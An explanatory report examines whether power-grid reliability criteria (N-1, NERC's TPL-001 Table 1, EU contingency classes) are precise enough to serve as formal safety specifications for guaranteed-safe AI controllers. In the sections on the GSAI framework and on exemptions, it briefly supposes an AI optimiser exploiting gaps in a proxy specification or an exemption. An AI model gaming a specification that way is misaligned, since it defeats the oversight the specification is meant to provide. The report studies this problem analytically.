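# N-1 and probabilistic reliability criteria for power grids as formal safety specifications

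## What N-1 means and what a formal safety specification needs

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations that carries electricity from power stations to the places that use it. Grid operators, called transmission system operators (TSOs) in Europe, follow written reliability criteria that set out what the grid must withstand. The best known is N-1, which requires a grid with N components in service to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Most power systems in the world run this way, according to *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018). Engineers who know their own network apply the criterion every day and settle doubtful cases from experience. A computer checking the same criterion can use only what someone has written down, and the one-sentence definition of N-1 leaves much unspecified.

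### When a line trips

In an alternating-current network, power divides among all available paths according to their impedance, roughly the opposition each path offers to the current. Operators steer these flows indirectly, mainly by changing how much each generator produces. When a line trips, meaning that circuit breakers open and disconnect it, the power it was carrying moves to the remaining paths in a fraction of a second.

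The lines that pick up the extra power heat up, expand and sag. Over several minutes, a line may sag into a tree, or its protective equipment may disconnect it. Its flow then moves to the remaining lines, making each more likely to trip. If this continues until a wide area loses supply, engineers call it a cascade. Cascades can also happen when voltage collapses or generators fall out of step with one another, which can take only seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to react. The last defence is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

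A contingency is the unplanned loss of one or more components. The contingency list is the set of such losses that an operator or planner must show the grid can withstand. N-k extends N-1 to the loss of k components together, so N-2 covers pairs.

All of this concerns security, which *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) defines as the ability to withstand faults and unscheduled loss of equipment without disturbing customers. Security is separate from adequacy, which means having enough generation to meet demand. A grid can pass every N-1 check at noon and still have too little generation for a cold evening.

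### From working practice to law

N-1 began as a habit of network engineers, who built spare paths into their grids. *A transition roadmap towards probabilistic reliability management* (Rekinger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2017) describes how the principle developed in Europe, and was written for GARPUR, a research project in which seven TSOs took part. Operators analysed disturbances, looked for remedies and kept adding requirements to the principle. On that account, the present level of reliability came from these case-by-case additions and was not calculated from the cost of blackouts.

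In North America, compliance with reliability standards was voluntary until after the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first standards became binding in June 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and both can penalise utilities that break them. Canadian provinces apply NERC's standards under their own laws.

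The European Union put N-1 into a binding regulation in 2017, the System Operation Guideline. ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, drafted the rules. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, approves common methods that the TSOs develop under them, and national regulators enforce the rules. In Australia, a rule-making commission writes the National Electricity Rules, the market operator AEMO runs the eastern and south-eastern grid under them, and a separate regulator enforces them. In the Australian rules, "credible contingency" is the formal term for a failure likely enough that AEMO must run the grid to withstand it.

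The EU has the tidiest legal definition of N-1. As reproduced in the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, it requires the elements still operating in a TSO's area after a contingency to be "capable of accommodating the new operational situation without violating operational security limits". The number one appears only in the criterion's name, so how many simultaneous failures the grid must survive depends entirely on what counts as a contingency.

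### N-1 as a formula

Let x be a schedule: which generators run, at what output, with which lines in service. Let C be the contingency list and L the limits on currents, voltages and so on. Write s(x, c) for the state in which the grid settles if contingency c strikes while it is running schedule x. Then N-1 reads:

x is acceptable if, for every c in C, the state s(x, c) lies within L.

The schedule must also respect the limits with nothing out of service, so C includes the case in which no component fails.

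A network small enough to solve by hand shows the formula at work. Three identical parallel lines join a group of power stations to a city and share the flow equally. Each can carry 400 megawatts (MW) continuously, or 480 MW for 15 minutes. With all three lines in service, 1,200 MW fits. Now put the loss of each single line on the list and take 400 MW as the limit. If the total flow is F, each line carries F/3. When one trips, its share splits evenly between the other two, and each of them then carries

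F/3 + ½ × F/3 = F/2.

That must not exceed 400 MW, so N-1 limits F to 800 MW, which leaves a third of the capacity unused as long as nothing fails.

The factor ½ is the share of the lost line's flow that shifts to a given surviving line. In a real meshed network, this share differs from line to line, but engineers can calculate it from the impedances under the usual linear approximation. Each pair of a lost line and a surviving line then gives one inequality: the surviving line's flow before the outage, plus its share of the lost line's flow, must not exceed its rating. A security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF), a standard industry calculation, finds the cheapest generation schedule that satisfies all of these inequalities.

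The problem is hard to solve because it is so large. A grid with 1,000 lines has 999,000 such inequalities for single outages, and about half a billion if the list includes every pair. Engineers usually check only the outages that matter for the schedule at hand, adding more until tests show that the network is N-1 secure, as *Topology-based Approximations for N-1 Contingency Constraints in Power Transmission Networks* (2022) describes. This approach does not suit investment planning, where planners must consider many schedules and don't know the future generation. The linear approximation also covers only power flows on lines, so a schedule that satisfies it may still violate a voltage limit or let generators lose synchronism.

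### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

One school of AI safety research also needs rules that a machine can check. An AI system that behaves well in every test may still fail in a situation that nobody tested, so *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing or supplementing tests with quantitative guarantees, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces evidence that others can audit. This evidence may be a formal proof or, where a proof is not feasible, a bound on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

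N-1 seems to fit this scheme. The function s, which maps a schedule and a failure to a new grid state, is the world model. The list of failures and the limits are the specification, and the software that checks the inequalities is the verifier.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a proof covers n steps and the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A grid controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of model error per step lowers the guaranteed probability to about 90 per cent for the year.

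They also rank safety specifications by strength, from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans want in every context. N-1 probably belongs at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize. They note that writing such rules is already routine in the design of automatic controllers. But they also think a specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.

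None of their eight worked examples is a power grid. The proposal to start with grids came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, where Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, named grid balancing as a possible early demonstration and set out seven conditions that a good first application should meet. Grid operation does well on most of them. The physics is known, and the difficulty lies in the number of moving parts. Instances of the problem run from trivial to beyond present methods. Existing controllers provide a baseline for comparison, and the need for trust is high: according to the ZERO Institute's *SAGEflex*, an ARIA-funded grid project at Oxford, the lack of safety guarantees has kept system operators from adopting AI methods that researchers have worked on at length. (ARIA has since turned the programme's first applications towards cybersecurity,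 as its new director Nora Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026.)

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes a process in which domain experts, with help from AI, turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations, and the AI system must then prove that its actions keep every such quantity within bounds. A minimum voltage is easy to translate because it is already a number. The seven conditions do not include whether the field has a safety rule precise enough to translate. For grids, the obvious candidate is N-1.

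### Five blanks

The formula has only two visible blanks, C and L. Three more come to light when an engineer tries to use it, and a fuller version gives each a symbol:

x is acceptable if, for every operating condition w in W and every contingency c in C, there is an action a in A such that the resulting state lies within the limits L and the supply lost is no more than D.

Published definitions of N-1 disagree about what belongs on the contingency list C. *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) takes the criterion to mean single line outages, on the ground that lines are more exposed to outside influences than other equipment. In *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019), the typical entry is the loss of one major piece of equipment, for example after a short circuit on all three phases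 of a line. The lecture notes on optimal power flow first count errors in wind and solar forecasts as contingencies, but limit the term to component outages when discussing N-1. Each reading is reasonable, and each gives a verifier a different problem. If two of the three lines in the example hang from the same towers and the operator lists their joint loss, the permitted flow drops from 800 MW to 400 MW.

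**The limits (L) and the actions (A)** are hard to separate, because the 480 MW rating is useful only if someone reduces the flow within 15 minutes. Rekinger and colleagues describe European practice in real-time operation as requiring the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, "possibly by means of post-contingency corrective controls". An operator may therefore run the three lines at 960 MW if power stations can be relied on to cut the transfer to 800 MW in time, and must otherwise stay at 800 MW. In the formula, this difference depends only on which actions A contains and whether they will be carried out in time.

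**Permitted consequences (D).** Rekinger and colleagues write that, in general terms, N-1 means the TSO can still supply all consumers after a fault in one relevant element. The EU definition requires only that the remaining elements stay within their limits. If the single line supplying a village fails, the village loses power while the remaining elements stay within their limits, so the grid meets the EU definition but not the first one. *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* (2013) gives a third version, in which no single failure may result in a blackout. Whether the grid meets that version depends on whether one village losing power counts as a blackout. Most European TSOs apply N-1 strictly, but some accept looser limits where they can control the consequences, and some set tighter ones where the consequences would be worse. In the three-line network, a rule that let the operator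 disconnect 200 MW of customers immediately after a line trips would raise the permitted flow to 1,000 MW.

**Operating conditions (W).** Control-room operators check the present state of the grid. Hours or days ahead, European operators check that the system would survive any single contingency under the most likely conditions, so a schedule can satisfy N-1 the day before and violate it when the wind drops. For investments years ahead, they use a fixed set of cases, such as winter and summer peaks and dips in demand. Even the present state is only partly known to any one operator. *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* points out that hundreds of organisations run portions of each interconnected American grid and that none of them knows the state of the whole. If a neighbour's trades push an unforeseen 100 MW through the three lines, only 700 MW is left for the operator's own schedule.

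Even with all five blanks filled, the specification gives full weight to every listed failure and no weight to any other, regardless of probability.

### Two answers

One possible answer is that the reliability criteria are already usable as specifications. On this view, the one-sentence version of N-1 has blanks because it is only a summary, and the standards behind it fill them in with many pages of tables, ratings and deadlines. Control-room software has checked contingency lists for decades. Translating the standards into a formal language would still be laborious, but it would require no new decisions about safety.

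The opposite answer is that the criteria are conventions that rest on judgment. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (2016) notes that operators apply N-1 "with slightly different interpretations in different control areas". Such differences are workable in a convention because the people who interpret it also answer for the result. That changes with an automatic controller. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for safety may agree with human judgment in ordinary circumstances but diverge from it once a system optimises against the proxy. Grids already have a mild form of this problem, because the cheapest schedule tends to be right at a limit. A more capable optimiser would also find whatever the contingency list had left out.

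One can decide between the two by giving the same standard and network data to two competent engineers who do not confer. If they arrive at the same set of acceptable schedules, the standard works as a specification. If one allows 800 MW on the three lines and the other 960 MW, and each can defend the figure from the text, someone has to make a further choice before a machine can check anything. A standard might also pass this test and still permit schedules that end in a blackout, which is a separate defect that only the record of real failures can reveal.

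## Which failures to withstand: the North American planning table

In North American grid planning, the contingency list in the N-1 formula comes from Table 1 of NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1). This standard binds the planners who decide years ahead what to build, while control-room operators follow separate standards. Each year, planners must simulate how their part of the bulk electric system, roughly everything at 100 kilovolts (kV) and above, would perform after the events in the table. Where it would fall short, they must write a corrective action plan, which may call for a new line, different protective equipment or a new operating procedure. The standard took effect on 1 July 2023 and was the version on the agenda of Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF)* (2025) in November 2025.

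### Eight categories

Table 1 sorts events into categories P0 to P7. It separates extra-high voltage (EHV), above 300 kV, from high voltage (HV), 300 kV and below. It also specifies the type of fault, or short circuit, that planners must simulate. A fault may involve all three phases of a line or run from one phase to ground. The three-phase fault is more severe, so a planner who shows that the grid withstands it need not simulate the single-phase fault.

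Two further columns deal with consequences. One covers firm transmission service, the transfers the grid company has committed to carry, and the other covers "non-consequential load loss". If a line fails and the village it feeds loses power, that loss is consequential. The table allows consequential loss after any event, whereas general definitions of N-1 disagree on this point. Non-consequential loss means disconnecting anyone else, usually to relieve equipment elsewhere.

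| Category | Starting condition | Event | Fault | May planners disconnect other customers or interrupt firm service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Everything in service | None | None | No |
| P1 | Everything in service | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device or pole of a direct-current (DC) line | Three-phase; one phase to ground for a DC pole | No, with exceptions |
| P2 | Everything in service | A line section opens without a fault | None | No, with exceptions |
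| P2 | Everything in service | Fault on a busbar section or inside an ordinary breaker | One phase to ground | EHV no, HV yes |
| P2 | Everything in service | Fault inside a bus-tie breaker | One phase to ground | Yes |
| P3 | One generator lost, then system adjusted | Any P1 event | As P1 | No, with exceptions |
| P4 | Everything in service | Fault on a generator, line, transformer, shunt device or busbar section, and a breaker sticks | One phase to ground | EHV no, HV yes; yes for both if a bus-tie breaker sticks |
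| P5 | Everything in service | Fault on the same equipment, and an unduplicated part of the protection system fails | One phase to ground | EHV no, HV yes |
| P6 | One line, transformer, shunt device or DC pole lost, then system adjusted | Loss of another of these | Three-phase; one phase to ground for a DC pole | Yes |
| P7 | Everything in service | Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a DC line | One phase to ground | Yes |

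A busbar is the common conductor in a substation to which lines and transformers connect, and a bus-tie breaker joins two of them. Shunt devices, such as capacitor banks, support the voltage. Where the last column is "no" for P1 to P5, planners may still curtail firm service if generators obliged to change their output can compensate without any customer losing supply. The exception for disconnecting customers, footnote 12, is narrower and applies only to P1, P3 and a line opening without a fault.

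P1 and P2 are N-1 in the ordinary sense. P3 and P6 are sequences that engineers call N-1-1, in which operators have time to readjust the system between two losses. In P4, P5 and P7, a single cause can remove several components at once. None of the eight categories covers two unrelated components failing at the same time, which is what N-2 literally means.

A program that encoded the table word for word would have a gap. P3 starts with a lost generator, and P6 covers two losses among lines, transformers, shunt devices and DC poles, so neither covers a line that fails first and a generator that fails after the operators have adjusted the system. An engineer would probably treat P3 as covering this case, since the same two components end up out of service, but a program needs an explicit rule. Under another footnote, the lowest voltage among the lost components determines which rule applies,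 so losing more equipment can loosen the requirement. If a stuck breaker removes a 345 kV line, the planner may not disconnect other customers unless the breaker also removes a 138 kV line.

### What must hold afterwards

The conditions at the head of the table apply to every category. The system must remain stable, without cascading or uncontrolled islanding (an unplanned split of the grid into separate parts). No component may exceed its applicable rating, and voltages must stay within limits the planner sets.

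The stability conditions also require that no generator fall out of step with the rest of the grid after a P1 event. After a P2 to P7 event, a generator may fall out of step as long as the disturbance trips nothing beyond that generator and its own connections. The planner also decides how quickly power oscillations must die away.

In the simulation, the standard also requires planners to remove everything that protection systems would disconnect automatically, including generators whose voltage falls too low and lines whose relays would trip on overload. The simulation therefore includes the first steps of a cascade as well as the initial failure. Planners may count on re-dispatch (changing the output of power stations) and switching if operators can finish within the time that the ratings allow. The 960 MW schedule in the earlier three-line network therefore passes if power stations can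 respond in time.

When the voltage sags, some customers' equipment disconnects itself, which reduces the load on the grid. Planners may not count this reduction toward meeting the steady-state limits. Otherwise, an optimiser could meet the limits by letting the voltage fall.

### Extreme events

The table lists extreme events below the eight categories. They include the loss of two unrelated components before operators can readjust the system, a tower line carrying three or more circuits, a whole substation, or two power stations that depend on the same gas pipeline or cooling water. The list also includes wildfires, hurricanes and successful cyber attacks. A three-phase fault combined with a stuck breaker is an extreme event, although the same failure with a one-phase fault is an ordinary P4 event.

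Planners must simulate the extreme events they expect to be worst. If the simulation ends in a cascade, they must evaluate actions that could make the event less likely or less damaging, but they don't have to carry any of them out. A grid that would collapse after an extreme event can therefore comply with the standard. A formal specification would include these events only as a duty to produce a study, not as constraints.

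NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2018), which asked FERC to approve version 5 of the standard, calls this a risk-based approach. Planning events are more common, while extreme events are less common but potentially severe. Table 1 gives no frequency for either group, so a planner cannot classify a new kind of event from the table alone.

NERC drafted TPL-008-1, a separate standard for extreme heat and cold, after FERC's Order 896 called for planning requirements on extreme weather in June 2023. NERC shortened its usual comment periods to meet FERC's timetable. The fourth draft passed in November 2024 with 73.71 per cent in favour, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024). Final ballots closed on 6 December, as NERC's *Project 2023-07 Transmission Planning Performance Requirements for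 Extreme Weather* (2024) announced.

NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* applies to the same planners as TPL-001 and is meant to keep the grid operating reliably through extreme heat and cold. Temperature is a condition under which components fail, so in the fuller N-1 formula it belongs with the operating conditions W, not on the contingency list C.

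### Choosing what to simulate

A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single outages. Each component can also fail together with any of the 9,999 others, and halving the product removes the duplicates:

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs.

There are about 167 billion triples. At one second per simulation, one computer would finish the single outages in under three hours, the pairs in about 19 months and the triples in more than 5,000 years.

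In P3 and P6, operators adjust the system after the first loss, so the order of the two losses can matter and some pairs count as two contingencies. The standard requires at least seven steady-state cases, covering peak and off-peak demand in different years and variations on the main assumptions. Planners may reuse studies up to five years old if the system has not materially changed.

The standard requires planners to identify the events in Table 1 that they expect "to produce more severe System impacts" on their part of the grid, rather than search exhaustively. They must list these events and keep a written rationale for the choice. They must also consult neighbouring planners so that the list includes outages on adjacent systems that could affect their own. A verifier would therefore receive a list based on the planner's judgment, which the planner makes before running the simulations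 that could show it to be wrong.

Planners can simulate only the most severe events, provided they rank events correctly in advance, because a grid that survives those will survive the milder ones. For line overloads, the linear approximation ranks events quickly and fairly well. Ranking is harder for voltage and stability problems, because an outage that barely changes the flows may remove the voltage support a district depends on, and two outages that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

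A formal version of the rationale would be a proof that no event left off the list is worse than those on it, but NERC does not require one. The standard has four severity levels for violations. Failing to identify the events is at the lowest level, and failing to study P0 or P1 is at the highest.

### Footnote 12

For six years NERC and FERC disagreed over whether a planner may respond to a single failure by planning to disconnect customers whom the failure did not cut off. FERC's Order 786, in the Federal Register (2013), recounts the dispute. Footnote "b" of the first mandatory planning standards covered this question, and in Order 693 of 2007 FERC told NERC to clarify the footnote. In March 2011 NERC proposed to allow such disconnections if planners documented them and reviewed them in an open process with those affected.

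FERC sent this back in April 2012, in Order 762. It objected that the proposal had no criteria for when an exception was allowed and could lead to inconsistent results. NERC had meanwhile merged four planning standards into one, with similar wording in a footnote now numbered 12. FERC proposed to reject the entire merged standard because of that footnote, although it considered other parts an improvement.

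NERC filed a new version in February 2013, and FERC approved it that October in Order 786. Footnote 12 now caps planned non-consequential load loss after a single contingency at 75 MW in the United States. Any planned loss within the near-term planning horizon requires open meetings and a written account of how many customers would lose supply, how often, for how long, and what alternatives the planner considered. If the planned loss is 25 MW or more, or the contingency is above 300 kV, the planner must also confirm, before including the loss in the plan for the first year, that the regulators responsible for retail electricity do not object. NERC then checks whether the loss would harm the wider grid.

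If the city in the three-line network has no power stations of its own, operators can reduce the flow only by disconnecting customers. Footnote 12 then raises the planner's limit from 800 MW to 875 MW, because after one line trips operators can disconnect 75 MW and leave 400 MW on each of the other two.

In the order's discussion of the footnote, FERC doesn't derive the 25 MW or 75 MW threshold from the cost or probability of an outage. A program can check both thresholds, but not whether the regulators object. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, asked FERC which bodies counted, since the wording might include consumer advocates, state legislatures and city councils, and whether "does not object" meant comments from staff or a formal vote. FERC declined to narrow the list of bodies because each state arranges these matters differently, and relied on the open process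 to bring out objections. It also said planners should use the footnote rarely, and told NERC to report on how they used it.

### What version 5 changed

On footnote 12, FERC had pushed NERC from judgment towards numbers, but on maintenance it pushed from a number towards judgment. The version of the standard it approved in 2013 required planners to study known equipment outages only if they would last at least six months. Any program could apply that rule, but FERC found that shorter outages were common and could matter. Some components are so critical that, while one is out for maintenance, a single further failure could force planners to disconnect customers.

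The Federal Register lists three acceptable changes to the six-month threshold: removing it, shortening it, or defining a significant outage by megawatts or equipment ratings. Version 5 removed the threshold. Planners now select outages by a documented procedure or technical rationale, and may not exclude one solely because it is short. This is safer than the six-month rule but harder to automate, because two planners may choose different outages and both comply.

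The other main change concerns protection systems, which are the relays, batteries and wiring that detect a fault and open the breakers. If a part with no duplicate fails, the fault lasts until backup protection clears it, often by disconnecting more of the grid. In March 2009 NERC warned the industry that failures of single components had caused three significant disturbances in five years. *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations*, by Le and Kidney, lists them as the Westwing outage of June 2004, the Broad River disturbance of August 2007 and the PacifiCorp East disturbance of February 2008.

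FERC took up the problem in 2011, and NERC then collected data from planners for two years. According to NERC, the resulting study, published in 2015, found that such weak points were not widespread and were less common at higher voltages, but still posed enough risk to justify action.

The old footnote 13 defined P5 by a list of relay functions, so a battery or a communications link could fall outside it. The new one covers a single relay without a comparable alternative, a single communications system that the protection needs, a single direct-current supply at the substation, and a single control circuit. It excludes communications systems, direct-current supplies and the coils that trip the breakers if a control centre monitors them for failure. The direct-current supply matters most because its failure can stop all the protection at a substation, including the backup.

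Version 5 does not require duplicate components. If the simulation shows acceptable performance with the component failed, the planner does not have to do anything. The definitions also leave some discretion. A relay is left off the list if an alternative clears faults in a comparable time, and Le and Kidney, in their slides for auditors, answer "It depends" to the question of whether separate clearing times are comparable.

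Under the *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (Ianni, 2024), planners had to study the new P5 events from 1 July 2023 and have corrective action plans for any failures by 1 July 2025. They have until 1 July 2029 to carry out those plans and meet the table's requirements. Until then, a planner can comply with the standard while knowing that the grid would fail those requirements in a P5 event.

### One company's answers

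ITC Holdings, which owns transmission companies in Michigan and the Midwest, publishes its criteria for applying Table 1. They define a cascade as three or more additional components tripping after the initial event, or at least one additional trip that disconnects 1,000 MW of customer load or 2,000 MW of generation (ITC Holdings, 2025). By that definition, an event that trips two more lines and blacks out 900 MW of customer load is not a cascade, though other limits may still prohibit it.

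The company also sets the limits that the standard leaves to planners. After a contingency, voltage must normally stay between 92 and 107 per cent of its nominal value in Michigan, and between 93 and 110 per cent at ITC Midwest. Just after a fault clears, voltage should not stay below 70 per cent for more than half a second. Oscillations must have a damping ratio of at least 3 per cent. A planned re-dispatch may not exceed 600 MW and must bring the overloaded component below 95 per cent of its rating.

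The subsidiaries differ most in how much customer load they may plan to disconnect. Where the entry in Table 1 is "yes", there is no limit in megawatts. ITC's Michigan companies cap the total at 300 MW for most such events and at 100 MW for a fault on a high-voltage busbar. These caps include customers whom the event itself cuts off. ITC Midwest permits no non-consequential loss.

In the three-line network, suppose that two of the lines share towers for more than a mile, which makes their joint loss a P7 event. The surviving line can carry 400 MW, and the city again has no generation of its own. Under Table 1 alone, the planner may keep 800 MW flowing, the limit for losing one line, if equipment automatically disconnects 400 MW of customers when both lines fail. With the same network and federal standard, the limit is 700 MW under the Michigan criteria and 400 MW under those of ITC Midwest.

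ITC's planners may deviate from the company's criteria in unusual cases but must always meet NERC's minimum. They must also use engineering judgment to decide whether a re-dispatch or a planned disconnection is appropriate. ITC says that nobody can anticipate and test every possible contingency. It chose its contingencies as "an effective and practical means to stress the system", whether or not each one is probable.

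On that view, the contingency list is a sample of hard tests, and passing them is evidence that the grid can also withstand failures that nobody listed. The evidence is good if planners build a generally strong grid and then test it, but weaker if an optimiser designs the grid to pass those particular tests at the lowest cost.

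## Which failures to withstand: the European contingency classes

NERC's Table 1 gives every American planner the same list of event types. European law defines three classes of failure and requires each TSO to draw up its own contingency list from them. The classes come from the System Operation Guideline, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs how TSOs run the grid from a year ahead to real time, whereas Table 1 governs what planners decide to build.

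### Three classes

An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch, such as a line or transformer, or a single injection, such as a generator or a large customer. An exceptional contingency is the simultaneous loss of several components from a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is either the simultaneous loss of several components without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the "reference incident", the largest sudden gap between generation and demand that TSOs size their fastest reserves to cover.

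The Guideline does not explain what counts as a common cause. ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) adds examples and rules for turning the classes into a contingency list.

| Class | Examples in the methodology | Must a TSO list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Loss of one line, cable, transformer, voltage-support device, generating unit, large customer or component of a DC link | Yes, unless the consequences would always be acceptable |
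| Exceptional | A busbar or breaker fault that removes several components; loss of lines on the same towers or cables in the same trench; generators that trip together when voltage drops | Only if something raises its probability or the consequences would be unacceptable |
| Out-of-range | Loss of two or more independent lines, transformers, generators or busbars | No |

In the Guideline, an "(N-1) situation" means that one contingency from the list has occurred. If a TSO lists the loss of two circuits on the same towers, a grid that has lost both circuits is in an N-1 situation.

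The Guideline gave TSOs a year to propose the common methodology. ENTSO-E's *Supporting document to the all TSOs’ proposal* (2018) accompanied their draft because the binding text "inevitably cannot provide the level of explanation" that some readers might want. National regulators could not agree on the draft and asked the EU agency ACER to settle it (ACER, 2019).

After an expert panel examined the separation of the continental grid on 8 January 2021, ACER (2024) required TSOs to add the loss of a single busbar coupler (NERC's "bus-tie breaker") with overcurrent or voltage protection to their lists of ordinary contingencies by 13 May 2025. When a busbar coupler opens, every line may stay in service, but the power that was crossing between the two busbars shifts to other paths. Before this amendment, the methodology's examples of ordinary contingencies did not include this event, so a TSO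 could simulate all of them and still miss it.

### From class to list

Article 33 of the Guideline requires TSOs to take probability into account when they classify contingencies. They must list an exceptional contingency when operating or weather conditions "significantly increase" its probability, or when it would have a high impact on their own grid or a neighbour's. The article sets no numerical threshold for either test.

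ACER's methodology accounts for probability through "occurrence increasing factors". Geographical location and design are permanent factors. Temporary factors are operating conditions, weather or environmental conditions, and ageing or a generic malfunction. For each exceptional contingency, the TSO decides which factors are relevant and what triggers them, using past incident records where they exist. The contingency stays on the list all the time if a permanent factor applies, and otherwise only while the conditions behind a temporary factor last.

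A TSO must also list an exceptional contingency on the basis of its consequences alone if the damage within the TSO's control area, the part of the grid it runs, would exceed what national legislation accepts. Where there is no such legislation, the TSO's internal rules set the limit. The TSO also considers whether the cost of preventing the damage is proportionate to the risk, again under national legislation or its own rules.

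The same criterion allows a TSO to leave an ordinary contingency off the list, even the loss of a single line, if the consequences would never exceed the acceptable level. A program that checked schedules against every single-element outage would therefore reject some lawful ones.

A program could do much of the consequence assessment by simulating every busbar fault and double-circuit outage, adding up the customers who would lose power, and comparing the total with a threshold. But the national legislature or the TSO would have to supply that threshold and a rule for when prevention costs too much.

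### One busbar fault, two TSOs

In the earlier network of three identical lines, each able to carry 400 MW continuously, suppose that lines 1 and 2 end on the same busbar, line 3 ends on another, and no remedial action is available after a failure. A fault on the shared busbar disconnects lines 1 and 2, leaving line 3 to carry the whole flow.

Two TSOs in different countries each run an identical copy of this network. Both must class the busbar fault as exceptional, because the methodology uses it as an example of that class. Both also include the loss of each single line on their contingency lists, which limits the flow to 800 MW. They can lawfully disagree about whether the busbar fault also belongs on the list.

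The substations stand near the sea, where salt on the insulators can cause short circuits. The first TSO treats this as a permanent factor and lists the busbar fault all year, so its limit is always 400 MW. The second TSO finds no busbar fault in its records and decides the location is not relevant. But it treats maintenance work in the substation as a temporary factor, so its limit is 400 MW during the work and 800 MW otherwise.

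At 800 MW, a busbar fault would overload line 3, which would then trip and black out the city. The second TSO must therefore also consider the consequences. If its national legislation allows the loss of 1,000 MW of customers, the busbar fault stays off the list. If it allows only 500 MW, the TSO must add the fault unless it can show that holding the flow at 400 MW would cost too much for the risk avoided. Each TSO can defend its limit from the same European text, so two engineers working only from that text might reach different limits.

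A small change to the event makes even its class uncertain. Suppose a short circuit occurs on line 1 and the breaker that should disconnect the line sticks. Backup protection then disconnects the whole busbar, including line 2. NERC's table covers this as P4, but the methodology does not mention it, so each TSO has to classify it from the definitions. One TSO could argue that the short circuit is the common cause of both losses, which makes the event exceptional, while another could argue that the short circuit and the defective breaker are two unrelated failures, which makes it out-of-range, so that no one has to list it.

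### Failures across a border

A TSO must also list single outages in neighbouring grids that affect its own grid strongly enough. It measures the effect with an influence factor, which is roughly the share of the lost component's flow that shifts to a component in the TSO's own grid, adjusted for the difference in their ratings. In the three-line network, that share was one half. The TSO calculates the factor across several scenarios, taking other components out of service in turn, and uses the highest result.

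Each TSO chooses a threshold for this factor between 15 and 25 per cent. It also applies a lower threshold, between 3 and 5 per cent, to the share without the adjustment for ratings. If losing a foreign line shifts 20 per cent of its flow to a domestic line with the same rating, a TSO with a 15 per cent threshold must list the outage, but one with a 25 per cent threshold need not. ENTSO-E publishes the chosen thresholds, so an outside verifier can look them up. These are the most precise numbers in the rules on contingency lists, but they are based on electrical influence, not on how often the foreign line fails.

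For exceptional contingencies, the rules rely more on communication. When a factor applies to one, the TSO must tell the neighbouring TSOs that monitor its components, and each neighbour then checks whether the event endangers its own grid. If the TSO finds no factor, a neighbour that expects unacceptable consequences may still seek an agreement to list the event. The parties must then set a maximum cost, above which keeping within the limits would be disproportionate to the risk.

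That fits poorly with Article 33, under which each TSO "shall" list exceptional contingencies with a high impact on neighbouring systems. An engineer formalizing the rules would have to choose whether to encode a duty or an option to negotiate.

### System states

The Guideline uses the contingency list to define the state of the grid. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay within them after any listed contingency, counting the remedial actions available. In the alert state, it is still within its limits, but at least one listed contingency would violate them even after remedial action. In the emergency state, it has violated a limit. The blackout state begins when a TSO's control area loses more than half its demand, or has no voltage at all for at least three minutes. The restoration state follows once the TSO starts carrying out its restoration plan. TSOs must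 simulate the contingencies on their lists at least every 15 minutes to determine which state they are in.

Suppose the three lines carry 800 MW, with only single-line outages on the list, and one line trips. The other two now carry 400 MW each, which is within their ratings, but losing another would put 800 MW on the last, so the grid is in the alert state. Article 35 requires the TSO to restore the normal state as soon as possible and to treat the two-line network as its new starting point. If the TSO cannot count on remedial action after the next failure, it must reduce the total flow to 400 MW. European N-1 therefore requires operators to restore security after each loss, and a grid can lose many components in succession if operators have enough time between losses.

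These states are the part of the Guideline closest to a program, but their definitions contain errors that a programmer would have to fix. The emergency state also applies when the TSO has activated part of its defence plan against spreading disturbances, or when essential monitoring or analysis tools have been unavailable for more than 30 minutes. If the analysis software fails for 40 minutes while the grid is healthy, the grid meets the conditions for both the normal and the emergency state. The conditions for the alert state join four clauses with one "and" and two "or"s, without showing how to group them. On one reading, a grid with an overloaded line can be in the alert and emergency states at once. A control-room engineer would assume the worse state, but a program needs an explicit rule to do so.

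### When N-1 does not apply

Article 35 exempts TSOs from N-1 during switching sequences and during the time they need to prepare and activate remedial actions. The Guideline sets no maximum for that time. A verifier that required N-1 at every instant would reject lawful operation. If it copied the exemption literally, it could accept a controller that was always preparing an action and never finished. Overloads have a firmer deadline. After a contingency, a line may exceed its continuous rating only for as long as its temporary rating allows, and the TSO must have prepared the action that will relieve the overload.

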